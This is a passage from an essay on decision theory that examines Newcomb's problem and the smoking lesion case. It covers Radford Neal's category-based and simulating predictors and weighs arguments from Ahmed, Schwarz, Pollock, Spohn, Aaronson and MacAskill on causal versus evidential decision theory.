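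Neal also explains how such a situation could arise. People once believed, falsely, that smoking was correlated with cancer without causing it. Everyone wanted to smoke, but some people abstained because smoking seemed a bad sign. Researchers later found that the correlation had become real, but that forcing randomly chosen people to smoke did not raise their cancer rate. When they interviewed smokers and non-smokers, they found no difference in what the two groups believed or wanted. The only remaining explanation is that something makes people more likely both to get cancer and to use a rule that recommends smoking.

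Ahmed and Eells both dismissed this kind of lesion. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and that because CDT and EDT agree for them, the lesion can't work by affecting which theory people follow. Neal stipulates that everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells argued that a common cause cannot affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that people can try hard to be rational and still get decision theory wrong for decades, as the debate over Newcomb's problem shows. Both replies seem sound, though Neal's story is even less plausible than the original.

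Neal still thinks one should smoke. He asks the reader to suppose that people who strike her as rational get cancer more often than people who strike her as irrational, and then asks whether she would expect to avoid cancer by doing something she considered irrational. This is persuasive if she already thinks smoking is the rational choice, but an evidentialist doesn't. Neal accepts that an advocate of EDT might abstain, and asks how she would then explain away the intuition that Susan should smoke in the original case. The advocate could appeal to the tickle defence, because Susan could feel her desire and there is nothing to feel in Neal's variant. So the near-unanimous verdict on the original case doesn't automatically apply to the variant.

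### A predictor that sorts people into categories

Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem science-fictional. José Luis Bermúdez said that anyone who relies on it should describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires. Neal answers by describing a predictor that someone could build today, though doing so would be expensive and ethically dubious.

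The predictor assigns each participant to a category, for instance people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Height is unlikely to influence the choice much, but it is useful because it correlates with traits that might, such as sex.

Suppose there are two categories. The larger contains 80 percent of the population, and 5 percent of its members would take one box. The smaller contains the other 20 percent, and 55 percent of its members would. One-boxers then make up 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.15 of the population. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, it is right about 0.11/0.15, or 73 percent, of one-boxers, and about 89 percent of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, it has to randomize. If it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random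 13.9 percent of the larger one, it is right about 77 percent of both groups. EDT and CDT already disagree at 50.05 percent. (Neal thinks that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts, which changes his answer.)

It is difficult to find out how people in each category choose, because what they say about a hypothetical case may not match what they would do in a real one. The predictor therefore has to convince a sample of people that their case is real, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past participants. If the resulting data don't support the accuracy it claimed, it claims a lower accuracy to new people, and repeats this until the claim matches the data. It can then truthfully tell later participants how accurate it is.

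Schwarz describes a version of Newcomb's problem that needs no categories. You swallow a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes, and then learn that you also took it yesterday and faced the same two boxes. If you took only the opaque box yesterday, it contains $1,000 for your favourite charity today. If you took both, it is empty. The transparent box contains $10. You have watched many other people go through this, and the forecasts based on their earlier choices were correct. Schwarz thinks that many people in this position would be more than 80 percent confident that the story was true, which is enough for EDT to recommend taking only the opaque box.

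### What the agent may know

A predictor can be right about 77 percent of people without the agent having any reason to think it is 77 percent likely to be right about *her*. EDT uses her own probabilities, which is why Neal requires that nothing she knows should change her estimate of *R*. If *C* is the event that the forecast is correct and *B* is everything she knows, then

$$\Pr(C \mid A_1 \,\&\, B) = \Pr(C \mid A_2 \,\&\, B) = R$$

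This condition is easy to break by accident. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) introduces Newcomb's problem with a game show in which an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and is right 99 percent of the time. The first contestant, a single parent, takes one box and wins the million, while philosophy students in the audience scoff at her. The second contestant is one of those students, and Cassandra asked her only whether she studies philosophy. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves muttering that she would have got nothing if she had taken only that box.

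Neal points out that the student is right, though the story is meant to make two-boxers look foolish. She knows that her classmates favour two boxes and that Cassandra had no other evidence, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. If she took only that box, Cassandra would almost certainly have failed to predict it. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Cassandra can still be right 99 percent of the time overall, because so few philosophy students take one box.

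Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and has no idea what philosophy students think about the problem. She can then treat her own choice as a sign of what philosophy students usually choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if she thinks her background makes her unusual, Cassandra's record with philosophy students may be weak evidence about her own case.

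The condition holds if participants don't know which category they are in, which is plausible when the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants. It can also hold if they know their category but not how its members choose. Neal calculated what a participant should believe if she starts with no idea how people in two categories choose and then learns that *R* is 0.7. If the categories are the same size, her estimate stays at 0.7. If she knows that they contain 80 and 20 percent of the population, her estimate is about 0.72 if she is in the larger category and 0.63 if she is in the smaller one. With more lopsided starting beliefs, it can be as far from 0.7 as 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.287 if she takes two.

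Neal counts large departures of this kind as violations, but the theories can disagree despite them. EDT recommends one box whenever taking it raises the agent's probability that the opaque box is full by more than 0.001. In the lopsided example, that probability is 0.769 if she takes one box and 1 − 0.287 = 0.713 if she takes both. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $769,000 and two-boxing at $714,000, so the theories still disagree. The 0.001 threshold is easier to meet than Neal's condition, but the game show fails to meet even that, because the student learns almost nothing new from her choice.

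### One prediction for everyone

Neal suspects that people get confused by the idea that someone has predicted *their own* choice, so he constructs a problem without it. In his impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody, based on the share of the population that would take one box. Everyone's opaque box contains $1,000,000 if this share is more than half and is empty if it is less than half. Participants learn only that the share is either *R* or 1 − *R*.

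Take the adults of Toronto, with *R* = 0.8. Either 80 percent of them would take one box or 20 percent would, and a participant initially thinks these equally likely. She also sees herself as a typical Torontonian. If she takes one box, her probability that most people would do so becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Likewise, if she takes both boxes, she becomes 80 percent confident that most people would take both. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is therefore 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000. EDT recommends one-boxing, as it would with a personal predictor of the same accuracy, while CDT recommends two-boxing.

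The actual payoffs are as follows.

| | 80 percent would take one box | 20 percent would take one box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers get | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxers get | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers, even when one-boxers are the majority and everyone gets rich. But each participant takes her own choice as a sign of what most people would do, so two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich.

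The participant might wonder why her choice should match the choices of other people in Toronto. The cause might be the climate, genes that many local families share, or a book that a lot of people bought at the same shop. Neal considers it a great advantage of CDT that she doesn't have to find out, since none of these explanations would make it worthwhile to leave the thousand behind. He expects some people would smoke in both versions of the lesion case but still take one box here. He attributes this to quasi-magical thinking, which he believes is more likely when the causes are uncertain.

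### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In the standard problem, unlike in Toronto, one-boxers end up richer than the two-boxers around them. Nearly all one-boxers leave with a million dollars and nearly all two-boxers with a thousand, and everyone can foresee this. The best-known argument for one-boxing is based on this difference: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? The argument takes its name from *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981), though Lewis thought that two-boxers had an answer.

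His answer was that the two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because when they chose, "there were no millions to be had". Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, compares what each player could have won. A one-boxer who got $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, so she did nothing clever. A two-boxer who got $1,000 would have had nothing if she had taken only one box, so she made the most of a worse offer.

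But Lewis did not think this should persuade a one-boxer, and he called the result a standoff. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a predictor might reward irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to act irrationally *by the standards of EDT*. If people believe him, the act he has promised to reward has the highest expected value according to EDT. That makes it rational by EDT's standards, so the story is contradictory. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that people who are rational by their standards will foreseeably end up poor.

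Schwarz argues that comparing people's winnings would also justify bad decisions. People who fly first class are rich, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. He also describes a case, due to Frank Arntzenius, in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 percent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you are going to win. If you are going to win, the Red Sox bet wins $2 instead of $1, and if you are going to lose, it loses $1 instead of $2. EDT therefore recommends betting on the Red Sox every time, which loses 70 cents a bet on average. CDT recommends betting on the Yankees, which gains 70 cents a bet on average.

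Ahmed replies that the argument concerns what the agent can foresee given her evidence. Someone who knows that she will win her bet can foresee that a bet on the Red Sox will pay her more. Schwarz objects that judging decision rules this way amounts to judging them by EDT. He doesn't think his own side can do better. To compare winnings fairly, we have to compare people who face the same choice. A causal theorist counts two choices as the same if everything outside the agents' control is the same, including the contents of the box, while Ahmed counts them as the same if the agents have the same information. Schwarz concludes that arguments of this kind always beg the question.

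Suppose the impersonal problem is run in two towns with 100 participants each, and that 80 people take one box in the first town and 20 do in the second. In each town, the two-boxers end up $1,000 richer than the one-boxers. Across both towns, however, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000. Neal says that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument fails in the impersonal problem because everyone in a town gets the same opaque box. But when there is more than one town, an evidentialist can reply that the combined averages are the relevant ones, because a participant doesn't know which kind of town she lives in.

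Others have tried to break the deadlock. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells defends the causal reply and presents a new case in which, he argues, EDT's followers end up poorer despite having had the same opportunities. Ahmed denies that the case shows this in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2019). In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019), he also attacks the causal reply itself, comparing it with Frankfurt cases, a well-known kind of example about free will. In these cases, someone does something of her own accord, but a bystander is ready to make her do it if she shows any sign of choosing otherwise. Philosophers who use these examples typically say that she had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't also say that the two-boxers lacked an opportunity to get the million.

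### Pollock's gene test

Causal decision theorists have another argument that doesn't depend on comparing winnings. Nozick imagined a friend on the far side of the boxes who can see into the opaque one. The friend can't speak, but the agent knows that he would advise taking both, whatever he sees. Causal decision theorists argue that she should follow this advice, since she is certain he would give it.

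Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem*, argues that asking how the predictor works supports a form of CDT. In one of his stories, as Neal retells it, the predictor relies on a gene with two variants, one that inclines people to take one box and one that inclines them to take both. A test can show the agent which variant she has, and therefore what is in the opaque box. Pollock says that once she knows, she should take both boxes whatever the result, and nobody disputes this. He concludes that she should take both without the test, and that paying $500 for it would be foolish.

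Ahmed objects that the agent faces a different problem before the test than after it. Her choice is a sign of which variant she has only before the test, because afterwards she already knows. It could therefore be rational to take one box before the test and both boxes after it. Assuming otherwise means assuming that a sign matters only if it is also a cause, which contradicts EDT.

Ahmed's objection seems right about the argument's logic. The student who argued himself out of studying for his exam made the same kind of inference. Once he knew his result, he would have no reason to study, but that doesn't mean he shouldn't study beforehand. A causal decision theorist says the inference fails for him because studying affects the result, but works for Pollock's agent because her choice doesn't affect her genes. An evidentialist says it fails in both cases because the act is evidence about the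 result. Pollock's story doesn't settle which restriction on the inference is correct.

It does have an uncomfortable result for EDT, though, which recommends refusing free information that would do the agent no harm. Suppose that the accuracy is 0.9, that the two variants are equally common, and that taking the test is no evidence of having either. An agent who takes a free test and then both boxes can expect 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. If she refuses the test and takes one box, her expected payoff according to EDT is $900,000. In the second scene of *Newcomb University*, a professor who follows EDT refuses information in much the same way. She is about to give her visitor an electric shock, because a machine probably gave the visitor twenty shocks last week if it predicted that she would refrain. When the visitor tries to tell her what happened last week, she puts her fingers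 in her ears.

EDT can also recommend paying for the test. Suppose that only people with the one-box variant tend to want it, since causal decision theorists consider it worthless. Buying it could then be as good a sign as taking one box. The agent would expect 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 − $500 = $900,500, slightly more than from taking one box untested. Neal thinks EDT would give similar advice in his version of the lesion case, where people would pay to find out whether they had the lesion and then smoke regardless, which he finds clearly irrational. An evidentialist can accept these results but has to explain why they seem so odd.

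Pollock thought that an informed agent could expect about $501,000 by taking both boxes if the variants were equally common. Neal objects that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, in which people who take both boxes expect to find the opaque one empty.

### A decision already made

A few philosophers agree that causes are what matter but still take one box. Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but came to find the complaint that predictors reward irrationality "self-pitying" (*Reversing 30 years of discussion*, 2012). He distinguishes the *decision*, a state of mind that includes an intention, from the *act* of taking the boxes. If the predictor responds to the decision, the decision causes both the forecast and the act, so someone who decides to take one box brings about the million by ordinary forward causation.

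Spohn develops the idea with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. At noon you would have no reason to drink, so it seems impossible to form the intention. Spohn thinks a rational person can decide before midnight to drink, refuse to reconsider, and then drink.

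In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, and that deliberation only reveals this to her. He thinks people can have commitments they have never thought about, just as they can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that it conflicts with the ordinary idea that people can think again and change their minds.

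Spohn's view has limited application to statistical predictors, even if he is right about commitments. He says that one should smoke if a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, but not if the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Likewise, he accepts that two-boxing is rational if a background factor influences both the forecast and the decision. A predictor that uses height and place of birth is relying on background factors, so by Spohn's reasoning the agent should take both boxes.

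Viger and colleagues defend one-boxing similarly, but appeal to the coherence of a person's state of mind over time. They compare the choice to a golfer's follow-through, which happens after the ball has gone. Golfers can't swing properly and then stop dead, so one who plans to stop on impact, perhaps to spare a sore shoulder, will hit the ball badly. They argue that the interview and the choice likewise belong to a single process. The comparison gives someone a good reason to become a one-boxer before meeting the predictor, as causal decision theorists accept. But it doesn't show that she should take one box once the interview is over, unless changing her mind is as hard as stopping a golf club mid-swing.

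### Whether concrete detail corrects intuition

Neal hopes that one-boxers will change their minds once they can picture a realistic predictor. His last example is a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The Norwegians are mostly Protestant and have read *Peer Gynt*, and the Italians are mostly Catholic and have read *The Divine Comedy*. The predictor may be using church membership lists, library records, restaurant orders or bowling scores, and it is right 80 percent of the time. If the agent knew exactly how these facts were connected with her choice, Neal says, she would clearly take both boxes. Since that is true for every possible set of connections, she should also take both when she doesn't know which set is real.

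This kind of detail corrects some mistakes. A reader who pictures a clerk going through library records is unlikely to think that the choice changes the earlier forecast, and can no longer dismiss the problem as impossible. Asking what Cassandra knew also shows what is wrong with the game show. If people take one box because of such misunderstandings, their verdicts should change, and the new verdicts deserve more weight.

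But the rest of Neal's argument is Pollock's inference with many possible causes in place of two genes. Ahmed would agree that an agent who knew all the connections should take both boxes, because her choice would then tell her nothing new. The dispute is about an agent who doesn't know them. A reader who has just pictured Norwegians, Italians and church lists can easily judge the case as if the agent knew the missing facts. *Newcomb University* mentions a similar defence for the professor with the stun gun, which is that readers take the view of the visitor, who remembers last week, and forget that the professor doesn't know what happened. So detail can lead readers to agree on two-boxing because, without noticing, they are judging a different problem, one where EDT recommends it too.

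Detail does not always favour causal thinking either. The game show is concrete, and it puts the winnings in front of the audience, which makes two-boxing look silly. Schwarz's pill is more realistic than most versions of the problem, but it links the agent to the forecast through her own choice yesterday, which may be harder to dismiss than a statistic about Norwegians. The verdict seems to depend on which details a story emphasises. Neal's details are mostly about causes, so the clarity he finds in his cases is weaker evidence for CDT than he thinks.

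In *Newcomb University*, Adam Elga says that the professor who shocks himself and the one who shocks her visitor face the same choice apart from "window dressing", yet most people's first reaction is that both are irrational. He concludes that a full defense of CDT or EDT must also explain why the intuitions against it are tempting. Neal explains one-boxing as quasi-magical thinking. An evidentialist could explain two-boxing in Neal's town by saying that readers imagine knowing what the agent doesn't. Nobody has yet tested which explanation is better.

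## Predictors that simulate the agent

Neal's category-based predictor is right about 77 percent of the time, which is enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. But in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal thinks such a predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If so, the agent can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and he argues that even a causal decision theorist should then take one box.

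### Why near-perfect prediction might need a simulation

A predictor can do better than sorting people into a few broad categories if it uses more facts about each person, down to the strengths of individual connections in the brain. But with enough detail, each person is unlike anyone the predictor has data on, and past statistics stop helping. Neal argues that the predictor could use such details only if it knew how brains work and could calculate what this person's brain would do. To reach an accuracy of 0.9999, it would have to follow the agent's deliberation closely. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or on whether their pencil breaks during a calculation, so the predictor also has to simulate the room they are in.

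Neal first wrote a paper on this idea in the 1980s, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, used it as an example of how a fantastic assumption can lead people astray. By then the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had thought of it independently and put it on his blog. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson calls predicting someone's choice of boxes "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could also predict everything else about her, because she can base her choice on anything. She might remember a summer camp, a counsellor and a confiscated candy bar, count the letters in their names, and take one box because the number is odd. To foresee this, a predictor would have to foresee which memories will occur to her and what she will do with them, so Aaronson concludes that it must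 contain a copy of her.

David Lewis had come close to this in 1979, when he wrote that the best way to predict him would be to build a replica of him, put it in a replica of his situation and see what it did. Neal finds it strange that writers who describe such a process don't ask whether they might be the replica.

### A causal argument for one box

Suppose the agent knows that the predictor runs one simulation of her. She cannot tell from anything she observes whether she is the real person or the simulation, so she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. This uncertainty is called self-locating because she may know everything about the world except which individual in it she is. Suppose also that she wants the real person to end up with as much money as possible, even if she is the simulation.

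Neal works out what the real person gets in each of the four possible situations.

| | She is real, and the simulation took one box | She is real, and the simulation took both | She is the simulation, and the real person will take one box | She is the simulation, and the real person will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
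| Gain from taking only one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000, as in the usual dominance argument. If she is the simulation, her choice comes before the predictor fills the real box, and it causes the predictor to put in the million or leave it out. Neither act is better in all four situations, so dominance doesn't apply, and CDT has to weigh them by their probabilities:

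$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-\$1{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\$1{,}000{,}000) = \$499{,}500$$

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin, even though her choice has no influence on the past. The predictor's accuracy, *R*, doesn't appear in the calculation, because the gain from one-boxing is the same whatever the other version of her does.

EDT also recommends taking one box. On Neal's figures, the expected value of one-boxing is $999,000*R* higher than that of two-boxing, which is nearly twice CDT's figure when *R* is close to one. The figures differ because an EDT agent also takes her choice as evidence that her other self will choose the same way, and counts the benefit of that. If *R* were 0.5, her choice would be no evidence of what her other self will choose, and the two theories would give the same figure.

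The calculation resembles FDT's, but the reasoning is different. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that an agent who may be a simulation can affect either the forecast or which boxes the real person takes, but never both, whereas an FDT agent treats her choice as settling both.

Nozick imagines a friend who sees the boxes from the far side and would always advise taking both. This gives two-boxers little support if the predictor simulates the agent. Neal replies that if the agent is the simulation, the friend may not be there, and if he is there and understands the situation, he will advise taking one box. This is presumably because he can't tell whether he is part of the simulation either.

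### Three simulations and a majority vote

A predictor that can't simulate people perfectly might run several simulations and go with the majority. Neal analyses a version with three, in which every instance of the agent, real or simulated, uses a random device and takes one box with probability *p*. The chance that at least two of the simulations take one box is

$$q = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

and the real person's expected winnings, in dollars, are

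$$u = 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000\,(1-p)$$

Average winnings are highest when *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6,000, which gives *p* ≈ 0.99983. The real person then takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times. This earns her about 17 cents on average and costs her only about 8 cents, because more than one of the three simulations will very rarely take both boxes. So the best policy beats always taking one box by about 8 cents on average.

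An agent who doesn't know which instance she is can arrive at the same number. She has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing loses $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, but her choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). She is willing to randomise only if the two acts are equally good:

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}(1{,}000) + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 2p(1-p)\cdot 1{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

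This again gives *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6,000. If she considered a *p* slightly above or below 0.99983, the same calculation would lead her back to that value.

Neal thinks the eight-cent gain refutes the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who must make a single choice. He suspects that this idea underlies some arguments for one-boxing. If they always did the same thing, the real person would get either $1,000,000 or $1,000, so randomising could never yield more than $1,000,000. The extra money comes from the rare occasions when the real person takes both boxes and most of the simulations take only one.

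That seems right about individual choices, but it doesn't refute the idea that all the instances share one decision procedure. Neal assumes that each instance expects the others to use the same *p*. An FDT agent who thought she was setting *p* for all of them would also choose 0.99983.

The case also exposes a weakness in the causal argument. If the agent is certain that every instance of her will take both boxes, the other two simulations will never disagree. Her own choice then can't change the majority, and taking one box costs an expected $250. CDT therefore recommends taking both, and she gets $1,000. Cooper and colleagues find a similar problem in another case with three simulations, where CDT can recommend either the best policy or the worst, depending on what the agent expects herself to do. The problem doesn't arise with a single simulation, because one-boxing then has an expected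 gain of $499,500 whatever she believes she will do.

Randomising increases expected winnings here only because the predictor takes a majority vote. Aaronson considers a predictor that calculates the probability *p* that the agent takes one box, and fills that box with probability *p*. Expected winnings are then 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1, so the agent should always take one box.

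Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. They describe a problem by a function from the probability that the agent acts to the probability that the predictor or another agent follows suit. If the function is continuous, so that small changes in the agent's policy change the response only slightly, simulations can reproduce the problem as closely as one likes. CDT then approves a policy close to the one the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. But Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who will randomise is not continuous. No fixed number of trial runs can distinguish someone who always takes one box from someone who does so 999,999 times in a million. Cooper and colleagues also prove that for some discontinuous problems, no reasonable set of beliefs about who one is will make CDT approve the best policy. Beliefs are reasonable in their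 sense, roughly, if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of her that may exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

### Consciousness and concern for the original

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can say the simulation would be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. The agent knows she has experiences, so she would know she is not the simulation. Neal accepts this inference. He thinks a prediction made with a zombie simulation should be treated like a prediction from categories, and that the agent should then take both boxes.

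A functionalist can answer that an accurate simulation would go through the same reasoning and also conclude that it was conscious and therefore real. So the agent can't work out which she is from the words of the argument alone. She could still have evidence if, as the functionalist's opponent thinks, experience is itself evidence and the simulation has no experience. Decision theory can't settle whether the opponent is right.

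The agent doesn't need to be confident of functionalism, though. If *s* is her probability of being the simulation, CDT favours one box whenever

$$1{,}000{,}000\,s > 1{,}000\,(1-s), \quad \text{that is, } s > \tfrac{1}{1{,}001}$$

Suppose she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the simulation is conscious and that, if it is, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. Then *s* is 0.005, about five times what she needs. Only someone almost certain that simulations aren't conscious should take both boxes on this ground. But the threshold is low because of the size of the prizes. With $3 in the opaque box and $1 in the other, as in Naito and Shirado's experiments, she would need *s* to be above 1/4, and doubts about consciousness could easily change which choice she should make.

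Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't simulate her. If something is certain to act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself. This would avoid the dispute about consciousness, but it would lose Neal's reason for the agent's uncertainty, which is that she can't tell whether she is the simulation. An agent who knows that the prediction has no inner life has no such doubt, and it is hard to see why she should think she might be the prediction.

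The argument also requires the simulation to care what happens to the original. The simulation will probably cease to exist soon after choosing and will never spend the money. Neal concedes that it might be indifferent to the real person. In that case, the agent should decide as if she were real, because nothing she does matters to her if she is the simulation. EDT and CDT then disagree again.

But Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the real person and is never sure that it isn't her. He even doubts that the attitude is coherent. If she doesn't care about someone who closely resembles her, then by the same standard she shouldn't care about her own future self, since she changes from minute to minute. This last argument needs more support, because many people think they have a special reason to care about their own future that doesn't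 extend to a duplicate, and the future self is connected to the present one in ways the duplicate isn't.

A better reply, from Neal (2006), is that the agent might have meant to give the money to charity anyway. If she cares about the charity, it makes no difference to her whether she or someone just like her hands over the cheque. Even without the charity, the simulation needs only a little concern for the real person. If the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, CDT recommends one box if the simulation values a dollar for the real person more than a thousandth as much as the agent would value a dollar for herself.

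### How likely she is to be the simulation

An agent that knows there is one simulation of it, and can't tell whether it is the agent or the simulation, would naturally give each possibility a probability of 50 percent. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post that makes much the same case for one-boxing, also uses 50 percent. But philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities when the number of copies is uncertain.

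*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013) adapts an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An experimenter flips a fair coin while you are unconscious. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each in an identical white room. If it lands tails, she wakes only you, in a white room. Many people say that on waking you should still think heads and tails equally likely. In a second version, 999 of the thousand rooms used after heads are blue. If heads and tails were equally likely before you saw the colour, finding yourself in a white room should make you almost certain of tails, because after heads you would probably have woken in a blue one. Many people find that conclusion as hard to accept as odds of a thousand to one for heads in the first version. But answering 50/50 in both versions seems inconsistent.

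The same disagreement arises with a less accurate predictor. Cooper and colleagues describe one that is 75 percent accurate and flips a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent. If the coin lands heads, it fills the opaque box at random, and if it lands tails, it runs the simulation and follows the result. If the agent gives heads and tails equal probability, then divides the tails probability equally between being real and being simulated, she assigns a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation. If she instead compares the expected numbers of real and simulated agents, which are 1 and 1/2, the probability is 1/3. With the standard prizes, under CDT she should take one box on either view, with an advantage of $249,250 on the first and about $332,667 on the second.

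Having an honest predictor tell the agent that she is real would either leave her uncertain or weaken the basis for the prediction. If the predictor sent the simulation the same message, the message was false there and can't reassure her. If it didn't, the simulation faced a different situation, so the predictor has less reason to expect her to choose as the simulation did.

### Other ways to predict well

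The weakest premise may be that high accuracy requires simulation. A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes the agent takes, which might depend on a small part of her brain. Aaronson replied that she *could* base the choice on anything else in her mind. Another commenter doubted that, since people's mental powers are limited. Besides, a predictor needs to know what people will do, and most people won't choose by consulting the names in their childhood memories. The first commenter added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could check whether someone had heard of it and accepted it.

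Neal's version of the claim is more modest, since he needs only some participants to be hard to predict. A predictor that can't foresee how undecided people will choose can be right 99.99 percent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers only if hardly anyone is seriously undecided. A wavering agent also has reason to think that a predictor relying on people's settled opinions will be less accurate about *her*, which violates Neal's condition that nothing she knows should change her estimate of *R*. In 2006 he argued that it was up to his opponents to give at least a hint of how near-perfect prediction could work without simulation or backward causation.

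This challenge is fair if the agent is wavering, but less persuasive if she has been a committed one-boxer for twenty years, because a predictor might then need only a short interview to predict her choice almost perfectly. She could be nearly certain that the prediction was correct without suspecting that she was a simulation. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the model is close enough to the agent to be a person. A forecaster might predict someone's choice correctly while leaving out most of their mental life, as people often do with their friends.

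Nobody knows whether a detailed simulation of a person is possible. In a world that followed classical physics, the predictor could in principle measure every molecule and calculate what would happen. Quantum mechanics does not allow an unknown quantum state to be copied exactly, so a perfect simulation is impossible, but thought may depend only on coarser features of the brain. Neal guesses that a conscious simulation much like the agent is possible in principle, but that for some people it would quite often choose differently from the original. He treats agents that are programs on a digital computer, which would be easy to copy, as a separate problem. Aaronson takes seriously the possibility that minds can't be copied, because it would avoid the puzzles about copies, but he says those puzzles are not evidence for it.

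Someone who met a predictor with a flawless record might not think first of simulation. A commenter told Aaronson that it would be simpler to suspect that the predictor could change the contents of the boxes after the choice. That suspicion would give her an ordinary causal reason to take one box, but it contradicts the description of the case, in which the contents are fixed before she chooses.

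### Whether it is still Newcomb's problem

In the standard problem, the agent knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes. An agent who may be a simulation doesn't know this, because if she is one, the predictor is still waiting for her answer. She is also unsure whether the boxes in front of her are real. Neal admits that this uncertainty may violate his condition that participants know how the arrangement works. If it does, he says, a Newcomb problem with near-perfect accuracy is impossible, and if it doesn't, the agent should usually take one box.

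A two-boxer can reasonably object that the second option describes a different problem. She said that the agent should take both boxes because the choice can't affect what is in them, but in Neal's case it may. Neal would agree that her principle still stands, since he applies the same principle to reach the opposite answer. But if she accepts near-perfect prediction by simulation, she has to explain how the agent knows it is real and can't simply stipulate that it knows.

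Neal also sets aside a worry that he says would be hard to ignore in practice. Someone who learned that a predictor could simulate her might wonder whether there was any real participant or any money. That possibility lowers the expected value of both acts without changing which is higher, because if no money exists, nothing she does can win any.

### Whether the method of prediction should matter

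On Neal's view, the right answer depends on how the predictor works. The agent should take both boxes if the predictor is a clerk with library records, but should usually take only one if it is a simulator. FDT's answer also depends on the method, because FDT counts a forecast as depending on the agent's choice only if the forecast comes from something like her decision procedure. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that this causes problems for FDT.

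He first points out that most ways of predicting someone's choice don't involve running her decision procedure. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor knows only which country the agent comes from. Or the predictor may have painted the transparent box her favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. But its inventors present its recommendation to take one box as a main reason to accept the theory.

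MacAskill then argues that there is no sharp line between a correlation and a prediction. Suppose a physical process S, such as a lesion, makes people inclined to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both. Now suppose S affects the money through a second person, who looks for S in the agent and fills the box if he finds it. This person is making a prediction, so MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT will want to take one box. Yet it seems arbitrary for the choice to depend on whether the causal chain includes a person, particularly one who barely understands what he is doing.

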